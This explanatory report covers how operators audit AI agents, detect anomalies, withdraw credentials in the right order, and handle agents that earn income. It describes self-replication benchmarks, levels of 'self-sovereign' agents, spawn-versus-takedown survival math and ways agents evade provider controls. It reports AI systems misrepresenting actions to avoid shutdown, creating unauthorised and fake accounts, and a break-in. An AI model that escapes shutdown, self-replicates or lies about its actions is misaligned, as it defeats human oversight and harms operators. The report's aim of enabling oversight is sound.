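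The agencies ask organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. This has to happen in advance, as one of their hypothetical cases shows. Several agents, each acting within its own narrow role, together approve a wrong payment, and no one can tell from the scattered logs which decision caused the error.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

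Suppose the agent deletes a file and writes that the file was a duplicate. An auditor can use a backup to check whether that was true, but it is much harder to establish whether that was why the agent deleted it. The model generates the explanation as text, like all its other output, and a planted instruction that caused the deletion could also have supplied the excuse. The agencies warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down.

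Readers also give such text too much weight. When Dai and colleagues asked a model to describe runs whose logs contained an invented sentence, it repeated that sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. All three models in the study overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words.

An agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can show investigators where to look. It helped the outside investigators after the break-in at Hugging Face, although they and OpenAI disagreed about the agents' motives. *AI Identity* describes this as a general limit, since an audit trail can record every action accurately without showing that the intent behind it was legitimate. An operator should therefore write rules about actions, which an auditor can check, rather than about motives.

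### Testing a claim against the records

In an invented example with realistic cases, Zhao applies these ideas to a firm that says of its agent, "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim, because it doesn't specify a period, what counts as approval or which records would settle it. Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March. For each one, a person must have approved the recipient and the exact attachment through the authorisation server before the email was sent.

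| What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's log, the server's log and the mail gateway agree on the approval, recipient and attachment | This email followed the rule |
| The agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the server's complete log contains no approval | This email broke the rule, so the claim is false |
| A storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour | Nobody can decide about this email |
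| The gateway delivered four emails, but the agent's signed log contains three | Nobody can decide about the fourth, because a person may have used the same account |

A single violation disproves the claim, but thousands of correct emails don't prove it unless an independent record covers every email the agent sent. An auditor who reports "no violations found" should also state which records could have revealed one. Auditors need "undecidable" as a possible verdict for cases like the third, because treating a lost log as compliance would reward operators for losing logs, while treating it as a violation would be unfair to the operator.

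### Reconciling the bill

Suppose another agent buys everything from one cloud company and has a budget of $600 for a 30-day month. At the end of the month, its operator compares three records.

| | Agent's log | Budget ledger | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines the agent requested | $310 | $310 | $310 |
| Storage | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Use of the AI model | $170 | $170 | $170 |
| One other machine | – | – | $72 |
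| Total | $540 | $540 | $612 |

The invoice lists the extra machine at $0.10 an hour for 720 hours:

0.10 × 720 = $72.

Since 720 hours is exactly 30 days, the machine ran all month. Someone had started it for a test and forgotten about it. The agent's log and the ledger match only because both cover the same requests, those that went through the broker, so the match can't rule out spending by any other route.

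The invoice also exceeds the $600 budget, so the cloud company did not enforce the cap. The ledger still showed $60 available. If the agent had spent that too, the ledger would have shown a total of exactly $600, and the invoice would have been $672.

A spending alert would probably have missed a machine that cost $2.40 a day. Comparing the cloud company's list of machines with the inventory would have found it on the first day. The operator should also compare invoice lines rather than totals, because a $72 refund on another line would have made the totals match.

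The operator has to check the invoice and the ledger against each other. A charge missing from the ledger points to spending outside the controls. A ledger entry with no matching charge may reflect a late bill, a payment whose outcome is still unknown, or a purchase that never happened. Free accounts and keys produce no charges, so the operator has to check the services' own lists for them.

### Access reviews

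An access review compares the permissions an agent has with those it has used. If G is the set of granted permissions, U the set it used during the review period and R the set reserved for emergencies, the operator should remove

G \ (U ∪ R),

that is, everything granted that the agent neither used nor needs in an emergency. An agent with 20 permissions that used nine, and has two others for emergencies, should lose the remaining nine.

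A permission that the agent needs on one day a year has about a 25% chance of showing up in a 90-day review period. A year-long period would catch it but leave unneeded permissions in place for longer. The group could review 90 days at a time and ask the data manager about annual tasks before removing any permissions.

The fact that an agent used a permission doesn't prove that it needed it, either. If a planted comment led the agent to read a confidential folder, its permission to read that folder would count as used even if no task required it. The reviewer should therefore also match each used permission to a task.

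Emergency rights, such as the right to restore the dataset from a backup, would fail any test based on use because they are rarely needed. The group should have a person hold them, or issue them to the agent for a few hours when someone declares an emergency, and send an alert every time anyone uses them. A rehearsal twice a year would show whether they still work.

Good measurements of unused agent permissions are hard to find. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) concluded from a user study that people still give agents more access than the agents need, but this isn't a count of unused permissions. Automatic detection isn't reliable yet. Zhao reports that his own team tested a set of five rules on 1,187 agent configurations, some of them synthetic. The rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every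 configuration scored 0.601.

On oversight in general, *AI Identity* cites a survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which organisations said they monitored or secured an average of only 47.1% of their agents. This is weaker evidence than the tests by Dai and colleagues, because the organisations were reporting on themselves.

Before choosing an agent product, an operator should check that it lets them change or withdraw the agent's permissions after a review. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. It found that most of the commercial agents let users change or withdraw permissions they had already given, but few of the research systems did.

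### Alerts and false alarms

Audits find problems after days or months, so the group also needs alerts. These events would justify one for the dataset agent:

- someone uses one of its credentials when no run is in progress
- a machine, account or key appears that isn't in the inventory
- the agent's permissions change, or it tries to change its permissions, logs or spending limits
- a run leaves no records, or the sequence numbers have a gap
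- the broker's record and the agent's log disagree about an action
- the agent repeats a refused request or tries another way to get the same result

These conditions are all precise and should rarely occur by accident. Alerts for "unusual behaviour" are much harder to use because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 6,000 actions a month, six of them harmful, and an alert catches 90% of the harmful ones. The table shows how the result varies with the share of harmless actions that also set off the alert.

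| False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4 | 59.9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 5.4 | 6.0 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 5.4 | 0.6 | 90% |

An alert that stays silent for 99% of harmless actions is therefore a false alarm 11 times out of 12 when it does go off. One person could check the two alerts a day from a single agent, but an operator with 50 such agents would get more than 100 a day, and people would soon stop reading them.

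Requiring two different signs of harm before an alert goes off can reduce false alarms. If each sign catches 90% of harmful actions, has a 1% false-alarm rate and errs independently of the other, 89% of the alerts will be real, but the pair will catch only 81% of harmful actions. In practice the errors are rarely independent, since a change in a supplier's file format could set off both.

The same calculation applies to people or software that look for altered logs. One model in the study by Dai and colleagues caught 85% of the altered logs but also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. If one log in 100 were altered, only 2% of its warnings would be correct. In the same study, comparing logs with a second record raised no false alarms in 84 attempts, although a true rate as high as 3.5% could still produce that result by luck.

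An accurate alert must also reach someone who understands it and has the authority to act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI traced an alert to its agents and let the evaluation continue. Alerts about the dataset agent should go to the data manager, who can stop the run. The deputy should do the access reviews, because the data manager would otherwise be checking their own decisions.

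## Withdrawing access

When an alert about the dataset agent turns out to be real, the data manager has to withdraw its access, which involves much more than stopping the run.

### Expiry, revocation, suspension and deletion

Access can end in four ways. *Expiry* happens automatically at a time the service set when it issued the credential. *Revocation* ends access before then, and the agent needs a new credential to regain it. *Suspension* blocks the agent temporarily but keeps its identity and settings so that someone can restore access. *Deletion* removes the identity itself, often along with its records.

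If the data manager isn't sure what has happened, suspension is usually the best first step, because a mistaken suspension only delays the group's update. Deletion should come last, because someone who deletes the account first may no longer be able to find out which keys it created. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. A retired agent has no access, but its entry remains so that an auditor can still match old log entries to it.

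Stopping the agent's process does none of these four things. The process runs on one machine, but the permissions are recorded by the services that issued the credentials. Those services accept a valid token whether or not the process is still running.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why other signs that work has stopped can also mislead. A service that acknowledges a cancellation shows only that it accepted the request. Revoking a token may not affect other credentials obtained with it, or jobs that a service has already accepted. In a small local test that didn't involve a real cloud provider, the researchers tried to stop an action that a program had already scheduled. The action still took effect in both runs where they only cancelled the task, and in the one run where they only stopped issuing new authority. It failed when the receiving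 end also refused anything under the old authority.

### If someone stops only the process

Suppose the group had set up the dataset agent without its current limits. At 10:00 on a Monday, just after the agent has received two new tokens, someone stops its process and does nothing else.

| What is left | How long it stays usable | What its holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour access token | Until 11:00 on Monday | Read and change the dataset |
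| 90-day refresh token | 90 days, plus up to an hour for the last access token | Obtain new access tokens |
| Cloud key without an expiry date | Until someone revokes it | Anything the key permits |
| Running machine | Until someone stops it | Run programs, at $48 a day |

The machine alone would cost $4,320 over the 90 days. The refresh token could last longer than the table shows, because some authorisation servers start a new 90-day period each time the software uses the token. Unless someone changes the schedule, the agent will start again on Tuesday morning.

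Let eᵢ be the time until item i expires, and rᵢ the time until someone revokes it or switches it off. If nobody can do that, rᵢ is infinite. Each item stays usable until the earlier of the two, so the whole withdrawal takes

T = maxᵢ min(eᵢ, rᵢ).

Suppose the data manager revokes the refresh token and the cloud key and stops the machine within ten minutes. The storage service checks only an access token's signature and expiry time, so nobody can revoke that token. If someone uses the refresh token just before the ten minutes are up, the resulting access token works for another hour, and T is almost 70 minutes.

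Withdrawing access therefore takes at least as long as the slowest irrevocable item takes to expire. If the data manager finished in two minutes instead of ten, the group would save eight minutes. Using access tokens that expire after 15 minutes would save 45 minutes.

### The order of work

An agent that can still get new credentials can replace the ones the data manager revokes, so the work should start there.

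1. Block new grants. The authorisation server stops issuing tokens to the agent, and the scheduling software cancels the next run. The data manager also closes any open approval requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a late click on "Allow" can run a step after the stop if the request is still on the screen.
2. Stop spending. The broker refuses new purchases but keeps existing reservations, because some payments may still go through.
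3. Revoke credentials at the service that issued them, since other copies may exist. If the group was replacing a key at the time, the old and new keys may both work for a while, an overlap that *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) recommends to avoid downtime. The data manager then has to revoke both.
4. Stop the machines, but keep their disks as evidence. The group's scheduling software normally deletes the machine after 20 minutes, so the data manager has to cancel that deletion or copy the disk first.
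5. Cut off delegates. The dataset agent has none, but other operators may have to cancel tasks one at a time. According to *Airlock* (2026), Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another, has no command that cancels everything and doesn't guarantee that a cancellation succeeds.
6. Preserve records. Someone copies the logs and the agent's notes to storage that the agent could never reach, before routine deletion removes them.
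7. Look for anything that isn't in the inventory, using the same sources as the monthly check and then the next invoice. The agent may have created accounts for itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

If a machine is attacking someone, the data manager should change the order and cut the machine's network connection first, since that may take only seconds. If two people are available, one can deal with the machines while the other revokes credentials.

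The group should also tell its two suppliers in writing that the agent no longer acts for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts in which the document that withdraws an agent's authority also sets the legal status of anything the agent attempts afterwards.

### How a revocation reaches each service

Revoking a credential at the authorisation server has no effect on a service until that information reaches it. Blackburn and colleagues point out that a valid signature and expiry date show that someone issued the credential and nobody altered it, but not that it is still in force. There are three common ways to close this gap.

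| Method | How long a revoked credential can keep working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The service checks with the issuer at each use | Hardly at all | One extra network step per operation; work stops if the issuer is unreachable |
| Credentials have short lifetimes | Until they expire | Frequent renewals |
| The issuer sends a security signal | Until the signal arrives and takes effect | Every service has to support the signals, and someone has to check that they work |

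Checking at each use slows a run about as much as a broker does. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers such a delay acceptable in most cases. It also discusses five-minute tokens, which the dataset agent would have to renew at least once during its ten-minute run. As a compromise, Blackburn and colleagues suggest letting a service rely on a recent signed status report, with a maximum age that depends on the risk. A service might accept a five-minute-old report for reading a public file but require a live check for a payment.

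Shared security signals avoid both the constant checks and the renewals. Under the Shared Signals Framework, an open standard, the issuer sends services a signed message when it revokes access, or services request new messages at intervals.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tests what happens when a revocation signal reaches a receiver but goes no further. The paper divides a revocation into six stages: the issuer records it, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement; the receiver stores the message; the gateways in front of the agent's tools enforce it; and no further effects occur. The test had two receivers with four gateways each, and the researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 were assigned to its gateways, which let all of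 them through.

The same thing happened in all 30 rounds on each of two installations. This shows that an operator can't treat an acknowledgement as proof of enforcement. The 50% figure doesn't estimate how often signals fail, because the researchers decided in advance which calls went through which gateway. In a further test, a live agent that chose its own actions made 145 changes after the revocation under the same kind of fault, and none when all the gateways enforced the revocation.

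Even enforcing a revocation at every gateway can fail to stop a request that has already passed its permission check. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) paused such a request in Kafka, software that passes records between systems. The request could still write a record after every server had applied the revocation. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a gate that blocks new requests and waits for earlier ones to finish before reporting the revocation complete.

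### Revoking a shared agent's access

Delegation makes it harder to decide who should lose access. Suppose an announcement agent and a newsletter agent pass texts to the same translation agent, which passes them to a proofreading agent. The group closes the announcement project and withdraws that agent's delegation to the translator. If the system also cuts off everything further down the chain, the newsletter loses its translator and proofreader for no reason.

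Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent keep its access as long as one independent authorised path to it remains. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that have a valid path from a person or other trusted source in the delegation graph G. If the operator withdraws a set of delegations R, the agents that should lose access are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ R).

If the group withdraws only the announcement agent's delegation, no other agent should lose access, because the translator still has a path through the newsletter agent. If it withdraws both delegations, the translator and the proofreader should lose access too. Software has to consider both withdrawals together. If it handles each one separately, it will find an alternative path both times and revoke neither agent's access. In tests on random graphs, handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of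 cases.

A system that covers only one organisation can also revoke too little. If the proofreader belongs to another company, the group's own software may never reach it. VERA therefore uses signed records of each delegation, which the other company can check without asking a central server.

The researchers replayed 1,960 withdrawals from workflows built with LangGraph, a common toolkit for agents. Cutting off everything further down the chain gave the right result in only 35.7% of them, and limiting the cutoff to one organisation did so in 49.0%. In 320 selected cases where a shared agent had another valid path, VERA always preserved that agent's access, while cutting off everything down the chain never did. VERA's perfect score means little because the researchers used its own rule to define the right result, so it is more useful to look at how often the simpler methods differ from it.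 The workflows were controlled examples, and these percentages may not apply to real organisations.

VERA's rule doesn't suit every withdrawal. If someone has taken over the translation agent, the operator should revoke all of its access, whichever paths remain. The rule also assumes that one authorisation is enough, so an agent that requires approval from two managers needs a different rule. VERA relies on other systems to deliver revocations, and the failures that Liu, Yu and Zhang tested can occur in those systems.

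When a project closes, an agent it shared with another project may keep its access and still have unfinished work from the closed one. For example, a translation agent might work for both an announcement project, which has closed, and a newsletter, which is still running. Zhu and Wang would let the announcement work continue only if the system explicitly moves it to the newsletter's authorisation. Otherwise the agent could keep using the announcement project's authority while appearing to use the newsletter's.

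### What a withdrawal can break

An abrupt stop can leave work half done. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six toolkits for building agents and found that in every one, some tools could complete an action after the user had seen the run cancelled. For instance, an email might still go out. Restarting an agent can also repeat actions. In both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, an action that came before an approval request ran again when the agent resumed. Three of the other toolkits avoided this because they kept finished work across the restart. Before restarting an agent, the operator should therefore check with each service which actions took effect.

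The dataset agent's interrupted work is easy to clean up, because the job marks a version as complete only in its last step. The data manager can delete an unmarked version and run the update again.

Payments need more care, because revoking a key doesn't cancel an order the seller has already accepted, and a refund may leave a purchased key working. If the data manager immediately revokes the broker's key to the paid source, the broker may be unable to check whether the last download went through. It is better to end the agent's access to the broker first and keep the key until the data company has settled every open payment. If the key has leaked, however, the data manager should revoke it at once and settle the payments by phone or email.

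Other people's systems may also depend on the agent. A university might load the dataset into a forecast every morning, and a missing file could stop the forecast. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a warning that ending an agent in a high-stakes setting can cause significant economic loss. The inventory should list who relies on each agent and what they can use in its place. The dataset's users can work with the last good version for a few days, but a hospital that relies on an agent for bookings would need staff who can take over by hand.

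If the group is retiring the agent, it can let the current run finish, warn the agent's users and then withdraw access. If someone may have taken over the agent, the data manager should stop the agent at once, even if that leaves work half-finished.

### How many organisations have a procedure

Few organisations seem to have written any of this down. In a survey the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance published in January 2026, 78% of organisations lacked a policy for creating or removing AI identities (press release, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities*). The alliance collected 383 responses online from IT and security professionals in August and September 2025. Oasis Security, which sells software for managing such identities, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

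The question was about "documented and formally adopted" policies, so some of the 78% may have an informal procedure or an unapproved draft. The release doesn't explain how the alliance found its respondents, and the sponsor benefits from alarming results. The exact percentage therefore deserves little weight, although the wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

About 24% of organisations in the survey said they took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible leak. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the identity company Aembit financed, 49% said they would contain an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its tokens, and 42% by shutting down the environment it runs in. Organisations that only shut down the environment would leave working credentials behind.

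### A drill with a measured time to stop

The group can time its procedure by practising it. The data manager's deputy prepares a test agent with the same kinds of credentials as the real one, but with access only to a test folder and free test records. Once a minute, a program requests a new storage token and tries to write a small file and download a record. A second computer uses copies of the tokens, as a thief might. The deputy sends an alert at a time the data manager doesn't know in advance.

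The results might look like this.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The deputy sends the alert |
| 10:06 | The data manager reads it |
| 10:08 | The authorisation server stops issuing tokens, and the next run is off the schedule |
| 10:09 | The broker refuses further downloads |
| 10:12 | The test machine shuts down |
| 10:22 | The second computer writes its last file |

The time to stop, measured from the alert to the agent's last successful action anywhere, is 22 minutes. The data manager finished the work at 10:12 and might have reported 12 minutes, but the second computer still had a token issued at 10:07 and valid for 15 minutes, until 10:22. Working faster after 10:08 wouldn't have shortened the time to stop. The group could use tokens that expire sooner, or add a rule at the storage service that refuses this agent whatever token it presents.

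The deputy should take the times directly from the files and download records, because a service's confirmation may come before the access ends. The test program has to keep trying for longer than the longest token lifetime, in this case for at least 15 minutes after the last revocation. If the group can't test a service, the deputy should record its result as unknown. Zhu and Wang's system does the same when evidence is missing, and never counts a timeout as success.

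The next morning, the deputy checks that the test agent hasn't started again, then restores its access and times that as well. The group should repeat the drill twice a year, once while the data manager is on holiday.

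## Agents that pay for their own operation

As a last resort, the research group can stop the dataset agent by no longer paying for its model, machines and data. This does not work if the agent has its own income.

### What an income changes

Suppose several universities start paying $900 a month for early access to the dataset, and the money goes into a wallet that the agent can spend from. The agent costs $600 a month to run. After a year it has saved

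12 × (900 − 600) = $3,600,

which would keep it running for six months even if every customer left. The group's budget of $600 no longer limits the largest possible loss either, because the agent can spend whatever has come in.

The group can still stop the agent as long as the group controls the wallet and the cloud account. If the agent opened its own accounts, or the only person with the passwords has left, the group has to ask the companies that host the agent, supply its model or handle its payments to step in. Those companies may want proof that the agent belongs to the group.

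An agent with a wallet can make payments without human approval, but whoever runs its servers can still shut it down. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists as a misconception the idea that a wallet alone makes an agent independent. An agent that earns money becomes hard to stop only if it can also replace the servers and accounts it loses.

### The argument that such agents are near

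*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could soon do all of this. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, without people taking part in its operation. The paper doesn't recommend building one. It describes four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
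| 1 | Use tools, with accounts and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down the server, whatever the agent's balance |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other servers | Providers remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Change its own methods and code when conditions change | The same, but the agent also adapts to the providers' countermeasures |

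The operator of a level 1 agent can do most of the work of stopping it without outside help. Qu and colleagues call stopping such an agent trivial, which is too optimistic if it has left working tokens and rented machines behind.

The main argument for the higher levels is that the parts already exist. Software can control a cryptocurrency wallet, rent servers, complete some paid jobs online and test changes to its own code. Some companies that sell access to models or servers accept cryptocurrency, so an agent might not need a bank account.

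At level 3, the agent's survival depends on a race between new copies and shutdowns. Qu and colleagues say that persistence becomes practical when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where the first rate measures how fast new copies start and the second how fast providers remove them. This isn't quite enough for survival. If both are constant rates per copy and the copies start and fail independently, a group of n copies still dies out with probability

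(λ_takedown / λ_spawn)ⁿ.

When copies start twice as fast as providers remove them, a single copy and its descendants have a 50% chance of dying out, while ten copies and their descendants have a chance of about 0.1%. Providers are therefore much more likely to remove every copy if they act early. They can also do better than the formula suggests, because a company that recognises one copy may be able to remove all the copies on its servers at once.

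Qu and colleagues name four barriers that remain:

- Nobody has shown that an agent can support itself for long. Most tests give agents one task at a time, whereas a business has to find customers and work across several services.
- Online platforms use identity checks and other tests to detect automated accounts, and may ban them.
- Strangers can trick an agent into giving away its money or its secrets.
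- Prices and platform rules change, and an agent that rewrites its own methods in response may make them worse.

Some people doubt that such agents will matter because they expect cloud companies and governments to prevent them. Qu and colleagues reply that central control can make these agents rarer but can't rule them out, since an agent can spread across companies and countries. That seems right, but making them much rarer would still prevent a lot of harm. They add that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did.

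Another objection is that developers have little reason to give up control. Qu and colleagues respond that an agent that doesn't depend on any single platform would protect its developer's income when a platform closes an account. They also expect the first such agents to share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. In either case, a person would still profit from the agent, and a court could hold that person responsible. With a shared wallet, the developer could also restrain the agent by withdrawing the money.

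Some people may give up that control on purpose. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* describes meetings with people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release such agents.

### The break-even condition

An agent can pay for itself if its expected income over some period at least equals its costs. In slightly simplified notation, Qu and colleagues' condition is

E[R] ≥ M + T + H + F + W.

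R is the agent's revenue. M is the cost of using the model, T of other tools, H of hosting, F of transaction fees, and W of work wasted on failed attempts. The formula has no term for replacing lost accounts, although the paper treats account bans as a significant barrier. If the agent loses k accounts on average and each costs a to replace, the condition becomes

E[R] ≥ M + T + H + F + W + k × a.

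Suppose an agent tidies spreadsheets for $5 each and completes 50 a month. Each job costs $2.80 in model use, tools, fees and retries, and hosting costs $60 a month. Every time a marketplace closes the agent's account, the agent misses ten jobs and spends $20 setting up a new account.

| In one month | No account lost | One account lost | Two accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 50 | 40 | 30 |
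| Income | $250 | $200 | $150 |
| Model use, tools, fees and retries | $140 | $112 | $84 |
| Hosting | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Replacing accounts | $0 | $20 | $40 |
| Left over | $50 | $8 | −$34 |

If the agent keeps losing two accounts a month, savings of $100 will last just under three months. The money would probably run out sooner, because a new account has no reviews and attracts fewer customers. If the marketplace requires an identity document that the agent can't provide, the agent may not be able to replace the account at all.

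The condition concerns averages, so an agent that meets it can still run out of money in a bad month unless it has savings. The condition also counts dishonest income the same as honest income. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue may drift towards spam or fraud if these pay better. They expect training that teaches a model to respect legal and ethical limits to reduce this risk but not remove it. An agent that steals computing time has no hosting bill, so it can survive on a much smaller income.

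### What controlled tests show

The best evidence on what agents can do comes from *RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *RepliBench* tested the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet and keep the copies running. With ten attempts at each task, the best of seven models scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of those 20 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Every model failed a simulated identity check like those banks use.

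Ten attempts are generous. A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

A real company might close the account after the first failure.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble getting copies to run on new machines and keeping access to those machines, the skills an agent would most need if someone were trying to stop it. These results are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better.

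At the time, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed at this in real conditions, because they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. For example, an agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four 13% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in the real world or would try to. A low score is more informative, since a model that can't perform the separate steps probably can't perform them together.

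*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, argues that earlier experiments gave too little weight to practical limits such as the cost of computing power. A test may show that an agent can rent a server, but not that it could still pay for it a month later.

An agent that takes over other people's devices wouldn't need to pay for servers. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that some models had copied themselves from start to finish in simplified tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Smaller models could do many of the steps but struggled with the full sequence, which Anthropic thought they might manage by the end of the year if they kept improving at the same rate.

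Outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the research. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

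### What agents have earned in public

A few people have given agents real bills to pay and published the results. The two experiments with the clearest figures both lost money. The figures are self-reported, and nobody appears to have audited them.

| | Experiment described on Manifund | samiopenlife |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About one month | 79 days |
| Income | $1.11 | $50 |
| Cost | About $300 for the server | About $2,370 |
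| Share of cost covered | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Source of income | Prizes for tasks that people posted | One contract |

In August 2026 a developer in Poland gave an agent a server and 21.5 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and told it to pay for itself. A month later the wallet held 22.61 USDC. The developer then asked for $8,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding website, to continue the project for six months. The developer wrote in the request that the agent fell short by a factor of about 125, but estimated the server's cost at $10 a day, or about $300 a month, which is roughly 270 times the 1.11 USDC the agent earned. The income figure is more reliable than the server cost because anyone can check the wallet's balance on a public blockchain.

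The agent's work seems to have been good enough. It made 50 submissions for prizes, none of which anyone rejected, and won first place twice, once against 128 people. What it lacked was customers. The developer counted 15,155 offers in the registry of services that accept payment through x402, with total sales of about $32,000 in 30 days. A single seller of gift cards accounted for 68% of that. The other sellers together took in about

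0.32 × 32,000 = $10,240,

which would pay for 34 servers at $300 a month if the sellers had no other costs. The median offer made two cents a month.

The second agent, which had a budget of $30 a day, reports its own results under the name samiopenlife in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. Its only income came from one customer, who paid for a small piece of software in the second week. Two writing platforms then closed its accounts without giving a reason, a third limited how often it could post, and one marketplace rejected all its bids. Within 40 days it had no working source of income. An agent's account of itself is weak evidence, and this one also asks readers to buy its essays. Its account still fits the break-even example, in which losing accounts costs more than the price of new ones.

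In a more successful example cited by Qu and colleagues, a man reported that his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that model would have about $32 a week left for everything else.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, is another of their examples. They note that most agents of this type rely on one source of income, usually the sale of joke cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's rules could end that income.

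This evidence leaves it unclear whether agents can support themselves. The request on Manifund includes the caveat that one agent run by one person may not be good enough, and people with profitable agents may prefer not to publish their methods. But the public evidence suggests that finding customers and keeping accounts are at least as hard for agents as doing the work.

### What providers can do

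If an operator can't or won't stop an agent, the companies it depends on may be able to. Each of their options has gaps.

| Measure | What it achieves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks before an account opens | Connects the account to a person who can answer for it | Someone can lend or sell a verified account, and a forged document may pass |
| Low limits for new customers | Slows the agent's growth and gives the company time to notice it | The agent can spread its spending over many accounts, and honest customers have to wait too |
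| Suspension | Stops a server, a payment account or access to a model | Copies at other companies continue, and a mistaken suspension harms a legitimate customer |
| Shared reports | Help other companies find the same wallet, software or operator | The agent can change its wallet and names, and a false report can shut someone out everywhere |

Spending limits and identity checks work better together. Suppose a cloud company limits new customers to $50 a month and an agent needs $400 worth of servers. The agent can get around the limit by opening eight accounts. If each account also requires a different verified person, the agent needs eight people or eight good forgeries.

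Identity checks may become less effective, though. AISI expected models to do much better at its simulated check once image generators improved. Agents can already open accounts where the checks are light. Eastern Eye's *When Anthropic and OpenAI crossed the line* reports that agents in an AISI test in July 2026 created fake GitHub accounts, which GitHub later disabled.

Suspension is the fastest measure, but its effect depends on what the company supplies. A hosting company can switch off only its own servers, and Hyperdimensional warns that a group of agents could spread over dozens of hosts. A company that supplies the model can stop every copy of an agent that relies on it, wherever it runs. An agent could avoid this by using a model that anyone can download, but it would then have to pay for more powerful machines of its own. Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself, since whoever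 has the key controls it. But the companies behind some stablecoins can freeze the coins at a particular address, and an agent can't use coins to pay a host that requires a card or a bank transfer.

Providers could also watch for signs of automation, such as a new account that rents servers at many sites within minutes. Qu and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, along with small costs and human checks for fully automated customers. Legitimate companies also automate their servers, so a provider would need to ask questions before suspending anyone.

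Gong suggests what those questions should be, under the name "Know Your Agent":

1. Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it?
2. What is the agent supposed to do, and with which model and tools?
3. Which accounts, wallets and keys does it hold, and what are its limits?
4. What evidence connects its actions to someone's instructions?
5. Who can pause it, withdraw its access or settle a dispute?

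The research group could answer all five questions from its inventory. An agent without an operator couldn't answer the first or the last, so a company that insisted on answers would have to turn it away. The method fails when someone gives plausible answers for an agent they don't really control.

Rules against money laundering require banks and many other financial companies to identify their customers, but Mao and colleagues point out that these rules assume the customer is human. If an agent controls an account by itself, it is unclear who the customer is, and criminals could use chains of agents to hide who receives the money. It is also unclear whether the agent or the person who deployed it would have to meet the rules for cryptocurrency businesses. In the United States, an agent that moves a lot of money could count as an unregistered money transmitter. According to Mao and colleagues,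 no country licenses AI agents as financial institutions.

A financial company should therefore treat the person or organisation behind the agent as its customer, and refuse the account if there is none. Renting out a server isn't a financial service, so these rules generally don't require a cloud company to check anyone's identity. Unless another law requires a check, the company decides whether to do one.

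### Should an agent be able to own property?

The law currently treats AI systems as software, and courts look for a responsible person or company. Qu and colleagues give the example of a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in which a federal judge allowed product liability claims against the chatbot's developers to go ahead in 2025. The chatbot itself had no legal standing.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a much more radical change than most. Agents would be the economic equals of humans, with identities that don't depend on any human operator. They would own assets, make binding agreements, and pay their own costs. They would also build a public record of past work, so that others could trust them without a company acting as intermediary.

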